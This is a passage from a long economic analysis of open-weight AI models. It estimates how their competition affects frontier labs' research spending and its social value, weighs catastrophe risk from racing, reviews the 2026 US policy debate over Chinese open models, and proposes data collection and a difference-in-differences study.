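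Any lab can adopt such a method for free, but closed labs seldom reveal whether they have, so outsiders cannot measure how much it saves them. A developer can also publish a method without releasing its weights, so the method counts as a benefit of open weights only if the developer would otherwise have kept it secret or if others needed the weights to make it work. Research on models' internals meets this condition better, because academics developed some of the tools for it on Llama before anyone applied them to closed models.

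Published weights also let companies do research they couldn't otherwise afford. The company behind the code editor Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. It could therefore spend its budget on making the model better at programming instead of training one from scratch.

Adding up these contributions requires judging how much research is duplicated. Suppose an open release costs a frontier lab $1 billion of gross profit and the pass-through is 0.3, so the lab cuts $300 million of research. The open developer spent $200 million on the model, but half of that went on rediscovering things the frontier lab already knew. The other $100 million offsets part of the cut, so the net loss of new research is $200 million. If the open developer would otherwise have spent the same money on a closed model, its spending offsets nothing, and the loss is the full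 $300 million.

### Why rising spending does not settle the question

Anthropic's computing expense rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, while open models became much stronger. Open models may still have reduced research, because the expense includes serving many more customers and research might have grown even faster without open competition. If computing expense would otherwise have reached $20 billion, open competition reduced it by $1.2 billion even though it rose overall.

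Other causes were also pushing spending up. Better models made investors expect larger profits, and closed rivals were spending heavily too. Labs sign contracts for computing long before they use it, so spending in 2026 partly reflects what they expected before that summer's open releases. A total can also hide losses in particular areas. In drug research, the number of new compounds rose while generics drove companies out of particular markets.

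Rising spending rules out the simple story that free models have already left frontier research short of money. It is consistent with zero pass-through on a small revenue loss, and also with high pass-through on a loss that other growth more than offset.

### A rough range for Anthropic

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.4 billion higher if it had grown by as many dollars as in the second quarter. Blaming this whole shortfall on open models gives an upper estimate of lost research. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Counting all $600 million as lost gross profit ignores any savings from cheaper models, which is reasonable for an upper estimate. The other $800 million would be revenue lost from customers who left or bought less. At a gross margin of 60%, that is $480 million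 in lost gross profit, which brings the total to about $1.1 billion.

At the assumed 60% margin, serving customers took about $6.8 billion of the quarter's computing and left $3.1 billion for research.

| Pass-through | Research lost in the quarter | Compared with research computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | $0.11 billion | 4% |
| 0.5 | $0.54 billion | 18% |
| 1 | $1.08 billion | 35% |

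The bottom row is hard to believe for a company with $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, but the top row is quite plausible for a single quarter. The pass-through should be higher if Anthropic and its investors come to expect open models to hold down profits for years, because that would weaken the case for every project that is close to breaking even. No study has estimated the pass-through for a frontier lab. If open models caused 25% of the shortfall and the pass-through was 0.5, about $135 million of research was lost that quarter.

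## Put a value on the lost research

In one quarter, Anthropic may have lost research that would have cost $135 million. The research's value to society could have been much higher or somewhat lower than that, because a lab chooses projects by comparing their cost with the profit it expects. Other people may receive most of the gain from a project, and some of the lab's profit may come at rivals' expense.

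### What the lab earns and what society gains

The private return to research is what it earns for the company that paid for it. The social return also counts everyone else's gains and losses. Users gain consumer surplus, and other developers gain when they copy a method without paying for it. Economists call these gains spillovers. Rivals lose when the new product takes their customers, an effect known as business stealing. The profit on those customers adds to the company's private return, but much of it is only a transfer from the rivals.

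Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research that brings in $150 million of gross profit, including $60 million that rivals would otherwise have earned. Users gain $120 million beyond what they pay, and other developers save $50 million by copying the method. Society gains

150 − 60 + 120 + 50 = $260 million,

so each dollar of research earns the lab $1.50 and is worth $2.60 to society. If users gained only $5 million and nobody copied the method, society would get $95 million for its $100 million. The lab would still earn $150 million and would still want to do the research.

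The projects a lab drops when profits fall are mostly those it expected to roughly break even. Their value to society is therefore about

cost of the dropped research × (social return ÷ private return).

### Estimates from the whole economy

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus used data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the value of new technology innovators keep. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as profit or pass it on through lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and that this extra profit shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. Over the whole life of an innovation, he estimated that they kept about 2.2%.

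This suggests that research that only just pays for itself is worth about 45 times as much to society as it costs. But this figure is too high for corporate research, because Nordhaus counted all productivity growth, including some that no innovating company paid for, such as growth from public science or from workers gradually getting better at their jobs.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated spillovers from business stealing. This is hard because firms that use similar technology often sell to the same customers. They measured how close US firms were in technology and, separately, in the products they sold. A firm tends to gain when others with similar technology do more research, and to lose when its product rivals do. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which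 alter how much research firms do for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is.

They estimated a social return of 55% and a private return of about 21%, a ratio of roughly 2.7. Smaller firms had lower social returns because they worked in technological niches where fewer others could use their results. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* examined three decades of data on US firms and found that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, with a ratio of social to private returns of about four.

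The result depends on how an economist counts the business that rivals lose. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) applied Bloom and colleagues' spillover estimates to 831 companies and got a ratio of 6.24, compared with 2.62 using an accounting method like Bloom's. The older method values rivals' lost output at its full selling price and adds it to the innovator's private return. The newer one counts only the margin between price and cost as a loss to society, since the labor and materials can go to other uses. The choice makes a large difference because a rival that charges 25% more than its costs has sales five times its profit.

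Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers avoided tracing spillovers at all in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They imagined the whole economy stopping research for a year. It would save that year's research spending, but output per person would miss a year's growth and stay lower ever after. The benefit per dollar of research is then

(growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research spending as a share of the economy.

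With growth of 1.8% a year, a discount rate of 5% and research at 2.7% of the economy, this comes to $13.30. Jones and Summers then allowed for delays before research produces benefits and for the investment needed to put new ideas to use. They found it hard to get the figure below $4, but counting health benefits or gains to other countries could raise it above $20. Their main assumption is that growth comes from the research spending they count. Like Nordhaus, they estimated an average rather than the value of the projects a lab would drop.

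| Source of the ratio | Value to society per dollar of research | Value of $135 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | $2.70 | $0.36 billion |
| *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* | $4.00 | $0.54 billion |
| *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* | $6.24 | $0.84 billion |
| Jones and Summers, simplest case | $13.30 | $1.8 billion |
| Nordhaus | About $45 | $6.1 billion |

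The first three rows are closer to what an analyst needs, because they come from corporate research. Research that a firm does only because of a tax break also resembles research that a lab drops after a small loss of profit. But none of these studies is about frontier AI, where labs keep most of their methods secret and compete to release similar models within weeks of each other.

### Whether frontier AI is worth more or less than average

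*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures business stealing between AI developers, using data on 358 versions of AI models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading model's share of revenue typically halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by about 96% in its first year. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share.

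Zhang and colleagues calculate that at least three-quarters of what developers spend on new versions in a year only replaces value that competitors have made obsolete. This makes the competition look very wasteful, but customers who leave an old model for a better one keep the improvement, even though the old model's value to its developer has collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that for every $100 million of benefit that buyers get from better models without paying for it, rivals lose about $75 million of profit. Because the benefit is larger than the loss, they conclude that developers invest too little. But if the innovating lab also earned $100 million, the social return would be only 1.25 times the private one. The estimate leaves out anything other developers learn from the new model. It also relies on a simple theory of how buyers choose and on data from OpenRouter, whose customers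 are unusual.

When several labs work on the same thing, the last one's research can be worth less to society than it costs. Suppose three labs each spend $2 billion trying to develop an ability worth $30 billion to society, and each has an independent 70% chance of success. At least one succeeds 97.3% of the time, so together they produce nearly $5 of expected value per dollar spent. But with two labs, the chance would have been 91%. The third adds only 6.3 percentage points, worth $1.9 billion, for its $2 billion. It still has reason to compete if the winner earns $7 billion and each lab is equally likely to win, because its expected earnings are then $2.3 billion, more than the $2 billion it spends.

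If competition from open-weight models made the third lab drop out, society would be slightly better off, even though the average return to this research is almost five to one. But if the three labs were trying different approaches, the third might discover something the other two would never have found. Outsiders can see that the finished models perform similarly, but not whether the labs did the same experiments to build them.

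Frontier research may also be worth more than other corporate research. Companies in almost every industry can use a better general-purpose model, including companies that do research themselves. If a model improves drug discovery or chip design, people who have never paid an AI lab benefit. And if AI speeds up AI research, each model helps to produce its successors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing labs mathematically and assumes that research becomes ten times as fast for the same computing between the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If this is even roughly right, an average taken from past corporate research could greatly understate the value of frontier research.

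A lab's knowledge also lasts longer than any one model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40 to 50% a year, much more slowly than the revenue share of a single version. Losing a final training run may therefore matter less than losing experiments that would have informed several later models.

### Valuing the delay instead

If one lab drops a project, another will often make the same advance later. Society then loses only the use of it in the meantime. An analyst can estimate that loss directly as

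length of the delay × extra value of having the new ability for that long.

Suppose Anthropic was spending $3.1 billion a quarter on research computing, as in the earlier estimate. Losing $135 million would cut that by about 4.4%. If progress slowed in proportion, the lab would fall about four days behind over the 13-week quarter. But extra computing usually brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that a lab needs four times the research computing to go twice as fast, which would reduce the delay to about two days.

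The value of those two days depends on what users can do while they wait. The table gives three cases with made-up values for the new model. Each value is the gain over the best model already available, minus the cost of running the new one. The last column subtracts the $135 million that society saves because the lab did not do the research.

| Case | Cost of the delay | Per dollar of lost research | Net effect on society |
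|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model is nearly as good, so the new one adds $50 million a week | $14 million | $0.11 | +$121 million |
| There is no close substitute, so it adds $1 billion a week | $286 million | $2.12 | −$151 million |
| As in the row above, but the lab's next nine models are also two days late | $2.9 billion | $21 | −$2.7 billion |

A dollar-for-dollar estimate puts the loss at $135 million in every case. The delay method gives from about a tenth of that to 21 times as much, and at the low end society is better off without the research. The simplest version of Jones and Summers' calculation gives about $1.8 billion, because they also assume that lost research holds back everything that follows. That assumption is reasonable for an entire economy, but a single lab can often catch up by learning from its competitors. It may also make up a two-day delay by launching sooner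 after training finishes.

Market prices are another way to value a delay. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mainly because new models arrive rather than because existing ones get cheaper. If every new model came out a week late, buyers would pay about 2.3% more for the same quality at any given time. In a market of $100 billion a year, that is about $2.3 billion for each year the delay lasts. Some of the new models that bring prices down are open-weight, so an analyst can't assume that less open competition would make prices fall faster.

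Larger cuts in research cause longer delays, but the delays are still less than proportional to the cuts. In Gan's example, a lab that puts half its computing into research takes 18 months to go from the first milestone to the second. Halving that share for the whole period adds only about four months, partly because the lab's total computing keeps growing, so a slower lab has more computing when it reaches the later stages.

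### Whether a slower frontier is a loss

All these estimates assume that getting more capable AI sooner is good. Many people disagree, and for them losing some of this research is a benefit. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI expressed a similar concern in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Slower progress would also give schools, courts and workers more time to adjust.

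Others point to the harm of delaying AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. Dario Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. About 5 million people die worldwide each month, so if such AI eventually prevented 1% of deaths, a month's delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the economist Matt Clancy used a figure of $70 in social value for every dollar spent on science. Clancy thinks making science more effective is worthwhile despite the possible dangers.

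People can expect enormous benefits from AI and also take its dangers seriously, as Amodei does. Much of the disagreement is about how far a delay would reduce the danger, which Gan uses a model to estimate. In the model, each lab gets the full advantage of arriving early but bears only part of the risk it adds, so labs go faster than they would if they agreed on a common speed. Three racing labs take 18 months to pass between the two milestones, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint expected value, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

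Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as a scenario rather than an estimate. The common rule also ignores what users would gain from having better AI sooner. But the model shows that the argument depends on how much each month of delay reduces the chance of catastrophe. At the racing speed, one more month would reduce it from 75% to about 73%. That is worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe would be more than about 46 times the loss from waiting a month. This is about four years of AI's benefits, and the loss from a catastrophe could easily be greater. If a month's delay reduced the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the loss from a catastrophe would have to be 10,000 times the loss from waiting a month, or more than 800 years of benefits.

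The delay helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. In the model, slowing down without that research makes things worse, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous systems that nobody has learned to control. A lab that responded to lost revenue by cutting safety research first could therefore end up slower and more dangerous.

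How much risk people should accept also depends on what they would gain from faster growth. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) weighs higher incomes against the risk of extinction. People should accept very little risk for extra income if it matters much less to those who are already rich, but they should accept more risk if AI also helps them live longer.

It is far from certain that open-weight models would slow the frontier in a useful way. They would probably slow some labs more than others, since a company with large profits from another business can keep spending when its AI revenue falls. In Gan's model, the risk falls much less when one lab slows down alone than when all of them do, because that lab's rivals slow down only partly. Competition from open models could also make a lab hurry to release its next model before it loses its lead.

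Gan finds that an ideal form of open source would slow labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would have to consider all the risk it added. But open-weight developers usually release a finished model some time after training, and often keep much of their research private. Gan also notes that publication reaches foreign rivals, which the paper's model leaves out.

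Publishing weights can also spread dangerous abilities, like the one GLM 5.3 showed with Firefox's security fixes, while slowing the labs that would have developed the next ones. A month's delay at the frontier might give defenders time to prepare for stronger models, but attackers would have the same month to use the models already published.

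## Add up the costs and benefits, and see why analysts disagree

One formula combines the effects estimated so far into society's gain from open-weight models:

net gain = D + B + O − p × L × (s − 1).

- D is the gain from new use and from real savings in running costs, after subtracting what the labs lose.
- B is the value of uses that need the weights themselves, such as private hospital systems and research on models' internals.
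- O is the value of the research that open releases add, minus its cost.
- L is the gross profit that the labs lose.
- p is the R&D pass-through.
- s is the total later value to society of a dollar of frontier research, discounted to today.

### Why the labs' loss drops out

Subtracting L separately would count the lab's loss twice, because D already includes it. In the example where the price fell from $10 to $4, D is the $250 that remained after subtracting the lab's $800 loss.

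L matters because the lab responds by cutting research by p × L. Society loses s dollars of later benefits for each dollar cut, but that dollar is freed for other uses, so the net loss per dollar is s − 1. If p is 0.25 and s is 3, the lab cuts $200 of research, society loses a net $400, and the $250 gain becomes a $150 loss.

L should include only profit on models that the lab would build either way, because s already includes the profit on models it never builds.

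Setting the net gain to zero gives the pass-through at which society breaks even:

break-even p = (D + B + O) ÷ (L × (s − 1)).

In the small example, with B and O at zero, this is about 16% (250 ÷ 1,600) if s is 3 and about 8% if s is 5. The table adds two more values of s and the case in which the lower price raises use to 250 units, which makes D $750.

| Value of a dollar of research (s) | Break-even p if use rises to 150 units | Break-even p if use rises to 250 units |
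|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 125% | 375% |
| $3 | 16% | 47% |
| $5 | 8% | 23% |
| $13.30 | 3% | 8% |

At $1.25, the low figure calculated from OpenRouter data, society is worse off only if the lab cuts more than a dollar of research for each dollar of profit it loses. At $13.30, the simplest estimate by Jones and Summers, a cut of three cents per dollar of lost profit is enough to make society worse off. If use does not rise at all, D is zero in this example, and losing any research worth more than its cost makes society worse off.

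### Applying the formula to the $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue describe their $24.8 billion as "revenue savings—or equivalently, unrealized consumer savings". Buyers would keep money that sellers would otherwise receive. MIT Sloan's summary of the study says the switch would save "the global AI economy about $25 billion annually", but that economy includes the sellers, whose revenue would fall by the same amount.

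To find L, an analyst has to convert the labs' lost revenue into lost gross profit. At roughly the sixfold price gap in the study, customers who switch would have paid the labs about $30 billion and would now pay hosts $5.2 billion, a saving of about $24.8 billion. Suppose the labs had a gross margin of 60%, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, and the hosts charge only what the models cost to run. The labs then lose $18 billion of gross profit, which is a transfer to the buyers. The remaining $6.8 billion of the buyers' saving is D, the saving to society, because the hosts spend $5.2 billion on work that would have cost the labs $12 billion.

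The labs' true margin could be quite different. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition among hosts rather than to better technology. If open and closed models cost the same to run, the labs' margin was about 83% and the whole $24.8 billion is a transfer. But the estimate of OpenAI's accounts for late 2025 implies a margin of only a third across all its products.

The simulation also held use fixed. If the price elasticity is one half, extra use would add about $10 billion to D. Switching costs and lost reliability would reduce D by an unknown amount. The cases below assume that the increase and the reduction cancel. Nobody has estimated B or O in dollars for the whole market, so those figures are guesses, and the values of p are only slightly better. The last column shows the net gain when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their middle values.

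| Input | Least favorable to open models | Middle | Most favorable | Net gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' gross margin | 80% | 60% | 40% | −$5.8 billion to +$11.0 billion |
| B + O | $0 | $3 billion | $8 billion | −$0.4 billion to +$7.6 billion |
| p | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −$8.2 billion to +$8.0 billion |
| s | 6 | 3 | 1.25 | −$8.2 billion to +$8.9 billion |
| **Net gain, all inputs together** | −$59.2 billion | +$2.6 billion | +$20.7 billion | |

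Lowering the margin from 80% to 40% raises D from $0.8 billion to $12.8 billion and cuts L from $24 billion to $12 billion.

On these ranges, s affects the result most, though the margin and p matter almost as much. The difference would be much larger if Jones and Summers' figure of $13.30 were right, because the middle case would then become a loss of about $34 billion. Because p and s are multiplied together, being wrong about both is far worse than being wrong about one. For example, with p at 0.5 and s at 6, the middle case becomes a loss of $35 billion.

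B could matter even more than s. Nagle and Yue left out spillovers and fine-tuning, which they think could be worth more than the savings they measured. If B alone were worth $25 billion, the middle case would be a gain of more than $24 billion. The small gain in the middle column means little, because it would be a small loss without the guess of $3 billion for B and O.

If buyers spent $9.5 billion in 2025 instead of $35.1 billion, D and L would both shrink by nearly three-quarters, but the break-even pass-through would stay the same as long as B and O shrank by the same proportion. Buyers who would lose by switching can also choose not to, which reduces both D and L. Some of the simulated switch has since happened. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1%.

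### What different analysts leave out

Nagle and Yue estimate what buyers could save without considering how labs would respond, so treating their $24.8 billion as a gain to society means assuming that p is zero and that none of the saving is a transfer. They ask how companies can justify the cost of training open models, but not what happens to the research funded by revenue from closed models. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, and the earlier *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) presented research by the foundation that was commissioned by Meta, a company with a stake in the answer.

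In its 2024 review, the NTIA expected open weights to have little effect on the most advanced developers, which amounts to treating L as close to zero at the frontier. The agency, which does not sell models, found too little evidence to justify restrictions, according to Straight Arrow News' *White House says no need to restrict “open-source” artificial intelligence*.

*Model Panic*, a paper from the R Street Institute, relies mostly on B. The institute is a free-market think tank that does not sell AI either. The paper notes that all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers run Linux, which anyone can copy and modify, and argues that open AI models could be a similar foundation. It does not account for lost frontier research.

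R Street also argues that restricting access to a model does not contain its capabilities. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations in April 2026, two security firms soon got comparable results on the same code using older open-weight models. This example is consistent with either a high or a low s. If the firms succeeded because Mythos had shown them what was possible, s is high, since Anthropic's research helped people who never paid for it. But if they could have found the same flaws anyway, Mythos added less than it seemed to, and s is low.

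Dean Ball of OpenAI takes the opposite view, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". OpenAI sells closed models and would gain if the government agreed with him. In the middle case, that slowdown would make open-weight models harmful on balance only if the pass-through, p, were above 27%. That is not absurd, particularly over several years, but no one has shown that p is that high.

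### The July 2026 letter and the debate over a ban

Parts of the US government wanted to restrict Chinese open models long before Kimi K3. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both efforts. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel later approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

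Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions the same day. Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting.

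On July 24 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter against restricting open weights. It had 25 signatories that day, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and more than 270 by August 3. The full text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights widen access, lower costs through competition and give customers control over their own data. They want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They accept that developers cannot recall published weights. They defend distillation in general and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful uses of it.

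Most of this is about D and B. The signatories do not mention research that closed labs might drop, and they say competition "spurs innovation", which would make p zero or negative. That is possible, because closely matched labs may do more research when competition increases. But the letter gives no evidence that this has happened in AI.

Many signatories would make or save money if open models stayed available. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that Replit, a coding platform that does not currently make its own models, could get cheaper ones. Two other signatories, Fireworks and Together AI, host open models. According to Tom's Hardware, the model developers among the first signatories had all already published weights. Mozilla, another signatory, campaigns for open models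 and has no frontier model whose sales it could lose.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since the company depends on selling closed models. Forlini suggests that it may be more worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. However, The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

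Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered such accusations in a statement in late July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He argued that banning American businesses from using these models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

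The Times' report and Amodei's denial can both be true, since limits on chips and distillation restrict Chinese rivals without banning open weights. Amodei justified the limits on national security grounds rather than by lost research. But they would also slow the companies that undercut Anthropic's prices, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in them.

Limits on distillation reduce L by giving labs a longer lead, and they leave published weights alone. But they also make future open models arrive later or turn out worse, which reduces D, B and O. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that its own defenses had cut extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99%. It acknowledged that they had also cost it some API revenue and could disrupt legitimate users.

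Testing could also affect open developers more than closed ones. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) argues that many safety rules favor closed labs because they can monitor their users and withdraw a model, while an open developer has no control after release. Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open models. He would still accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release if it proved necessary, which is similar to what Amodei proposed.

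Much of the remaining disagreement is about security, which the formula leaves out. The signatories expect broad access to help defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology, where developing a weapon could be much faster than developing and distributing a vaccine. Someone who expects large security harms can oppose an open release even if p is zero.

The administration backed away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive. Its framework for testing new models, finished in August, is voluntary and excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government has since taken narrower steps. A November rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify who is using their chips, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to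 American AI* (2026) reports. Zhou describes a House bill that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.

On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are already running, and penalizing illicit distillation. The committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the price and performance buyers want. If so, a ban would deprive American users of much of D and B until someone built an American alternative.

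### Middle courses

Several policies fall between a ban and unrestricted release. Each changes different terms in the formula.

| Course | D | L | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Lower | Lower | B falls slightly |
| Opening only smaller models | Lower | Much lower | Most of B remains |
| Licenses with revenue terms | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | O rises |
| Public funding of open research | Same or higher | Same or higher | O rises |
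| Prizes or buyouts | Higher | The public repays it | Less research lost |

Delaying the release of weights by three months would give the lab in the small example back $2,400 and cost society $750 of D. Both amounts cover the same three months, so the delay does not change the break-even pass-through. Delay helps only if the first months of a lead matter more to research than to users. They might, since in an earlier example a third month of lead decided whether a $3.3 billion model recovered its cost. Getting developers to wait would be difficult, because one that holds back its model may lose users to another open developer that does not.

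**Opening only smaller models** preserves most of B, because hospitals, farmers and most academics use small models, and it takes few sales from the labs' best products. Some closed labs already do this. OpenAI released its open GPT-OSS models in August 2025, two days before the stronger closed GPT-5. Brooks objects that if frontier models become necessary for useful work, everyone will have to rent them from a few companies, which he calls "digital feudalism".

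Suppose the open model's license requires hosts to pay the developer $1 a unit, and the hosts raise their price from $4 to $5. With the same straight-line demand, use rises to about 142 units instead of 150. D falls from $250 to $229, and the developer collects $142. If it spends all of that on research that would not otherwise happen, and each dollar of research is worth $3 to society, O rises by $283. Even if half the research duplicates what others already know, O rises by $71, more than three times the loss in D.

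Such fees can therefore fund research cheaply, but they make open models less dependable for buyers. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that depending on models that are cheap to adopt can become costly. The fees also go to the open developer, so they don't compensate a frontier lab that has lost sales.

The government could fund open research to replace what labs drop. In the small example, with p at 0.25 and s at 3, the lab cuts $200 of research and society loses $150 overall. If the government spends $200 on equally good research, and raising each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, society gains $190 overall instead. If the public research is only half as valuable, society still loses $110, so the result depends heavily on who chooses the projects. Public money might also displace private money. Zhou reports that Nvidia has already invested about $800 million in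 Reflection AI, an American startup that published its first open-weight model in October.

**Prizes or buyouts.** The government could instead pay a lab for its weights and publish them, much as Williams suggested it might have paid Celera for its genetic data. The lab in the small example would want $800, the profit it gives up. Users would get the low price, and the lab would have no reason to cut research. But at 30 cents per dollar, raising $800 in tax costs the economy $240, which leaves only $10 of the $250 gain. A buyout takes more public money than the $200 needed to replace the lost research directly, because it also covers profit the lab would never have spent on research.

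A buyout would also require someone to set a fair price for a model that an open one may match within months. The lab might also refuse to sell, since its weights could reveal methods it plans to use again. With a prize, the government avoids bargaining by setting the reward in advance and paying the first developer to reach a target and publish the weights. But it would have to choose a target that would still measure something useful when a developer reached it.

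## Collect the data that would settle the balance

In the middle case above, open-weight models bring society a net gain of $2.6 billion a year, which is too close to zero to rely on. The table lists the data that would improve each input, who holds it, and how far that input alone would have to move to turn the gain into a loss.

| Input | Data needed | Who holds it | The gain becomes a loss if |
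|---|---|---|---|
| D | Each customer's spending on every model, before and after open releases | Routing platforms, cloud providers, the customers | Switching costs and lost reliability outweigh the value of new use by more than $2.6 billion |
| B and O | How many organizations run models on their own machines, and what they would otherwise use; what open developers spend on new research | Those organizations and developers | Together they are worth less than $0.4 billion |
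| Labs' gross margin, which sets L | Revenue and serving cost of each model, month by month | The labs | It is above about 66% |
| p | Research spending apart from serving costs; investors' expectations before and after releases | The labs and their investors | It is above about 27% |
| s | What users gain from a stronger model, and how soon other labs would have matched it | Users and the labs | It is above about $3.70 |

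The last four thresholds all fall inside the ranges used earlier, so better data on any one of these inputs could reverse the result.

### What to ask for, and from whom

To learn how many open-model users would otherwise have paid a lab, an analyst has to follow individual customers across sellers, which no seller can do alone. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes a market split among marketplaces such as OpenRouter, public gateways such as Vercel's, and gateways that companies run behind their own firewalls. Many customers also buy directly from the labs. If a company moves its Claude use from OpenRouter to Anthropic's own service, OpenRouter's records look the same as if it had given up Claude. The customer's own bills are more complete, and an analyst would probably learn more from a few hundred companies willing to share theirs than from another year of platform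 totals.

Even complete bills would not show how customers respond to price, because sellers consider what customers will pay when they set prices. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) recommends that the platform vary its offers at random for at least one period. For example, a routing platform could give a random tenth of its customers 20% off an open model for a month, then check whether they spent less on closed models than its other customers did. It would need to record who saw the discount, so that it doesn't count customers who never saw the offer as having turned it down.

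Nobody can count local use from sales data. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one company may download a model many times while another downloads it once and runs it for years. Researchers can survey users, but the existing surveys are small. Mozilla warns that its samples of 39 developers in Oceania and 98 in Eastern Europe and its neighbors are too small to give reliable results.

Only the labs know what each model earns after serving costs. An analyst would need each model's monthly gross profit from its release onward, along with the dates when a closed rival and an open-weight model matched it. If profit usually drops when the closed rival arrives, open models cost the labs little. If it stays steady until hosts start selling an equally capable open model, L is large. The analyst would need data on many models, because a lab's next release also reduces the profit from its last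 one.

The best evidence on the pass-through would be the forecasts that labs use to approve or reject research projects, because they would show how many projects were close to breaking even. An auditor could publish the number of projects in each band of expected profit without identifying any of them.

### Compare tasks that an open model can and cannot do

A simple before-and-after comparison doesn't work in a market growing this fast. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that use of closed models from the four largest US labs grew nearly fortyfold on OpenRouter between January 2025 and July 2026, while their share of traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

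A difference-in-differences study deals with growth by using a comparison group. To study an open release, an analyst first sorts tasks into those the new model can do about as well as the closed ones and those it cannot, preferably before looking at any spending data. The analyst then collects weekly spending on closed models for each task, for perhaps three months on either side of the release, and estimates

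ln(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β × (Ableᵢ × Afterₜ) + εᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is closed-model spending on task i in week t. αᵢ allows for some tasks always having higher spending than others, and γₜ allows for anything that affects all tasks in the same week. Ableᵢ is 1 if the open model can do the task, Afterₜ is 1 once the model is out, β is the effect of the release, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

These figures are invented:

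| Weekly spending on closed models | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the open model can do | $10.0 million | $10.5 million | 5% |
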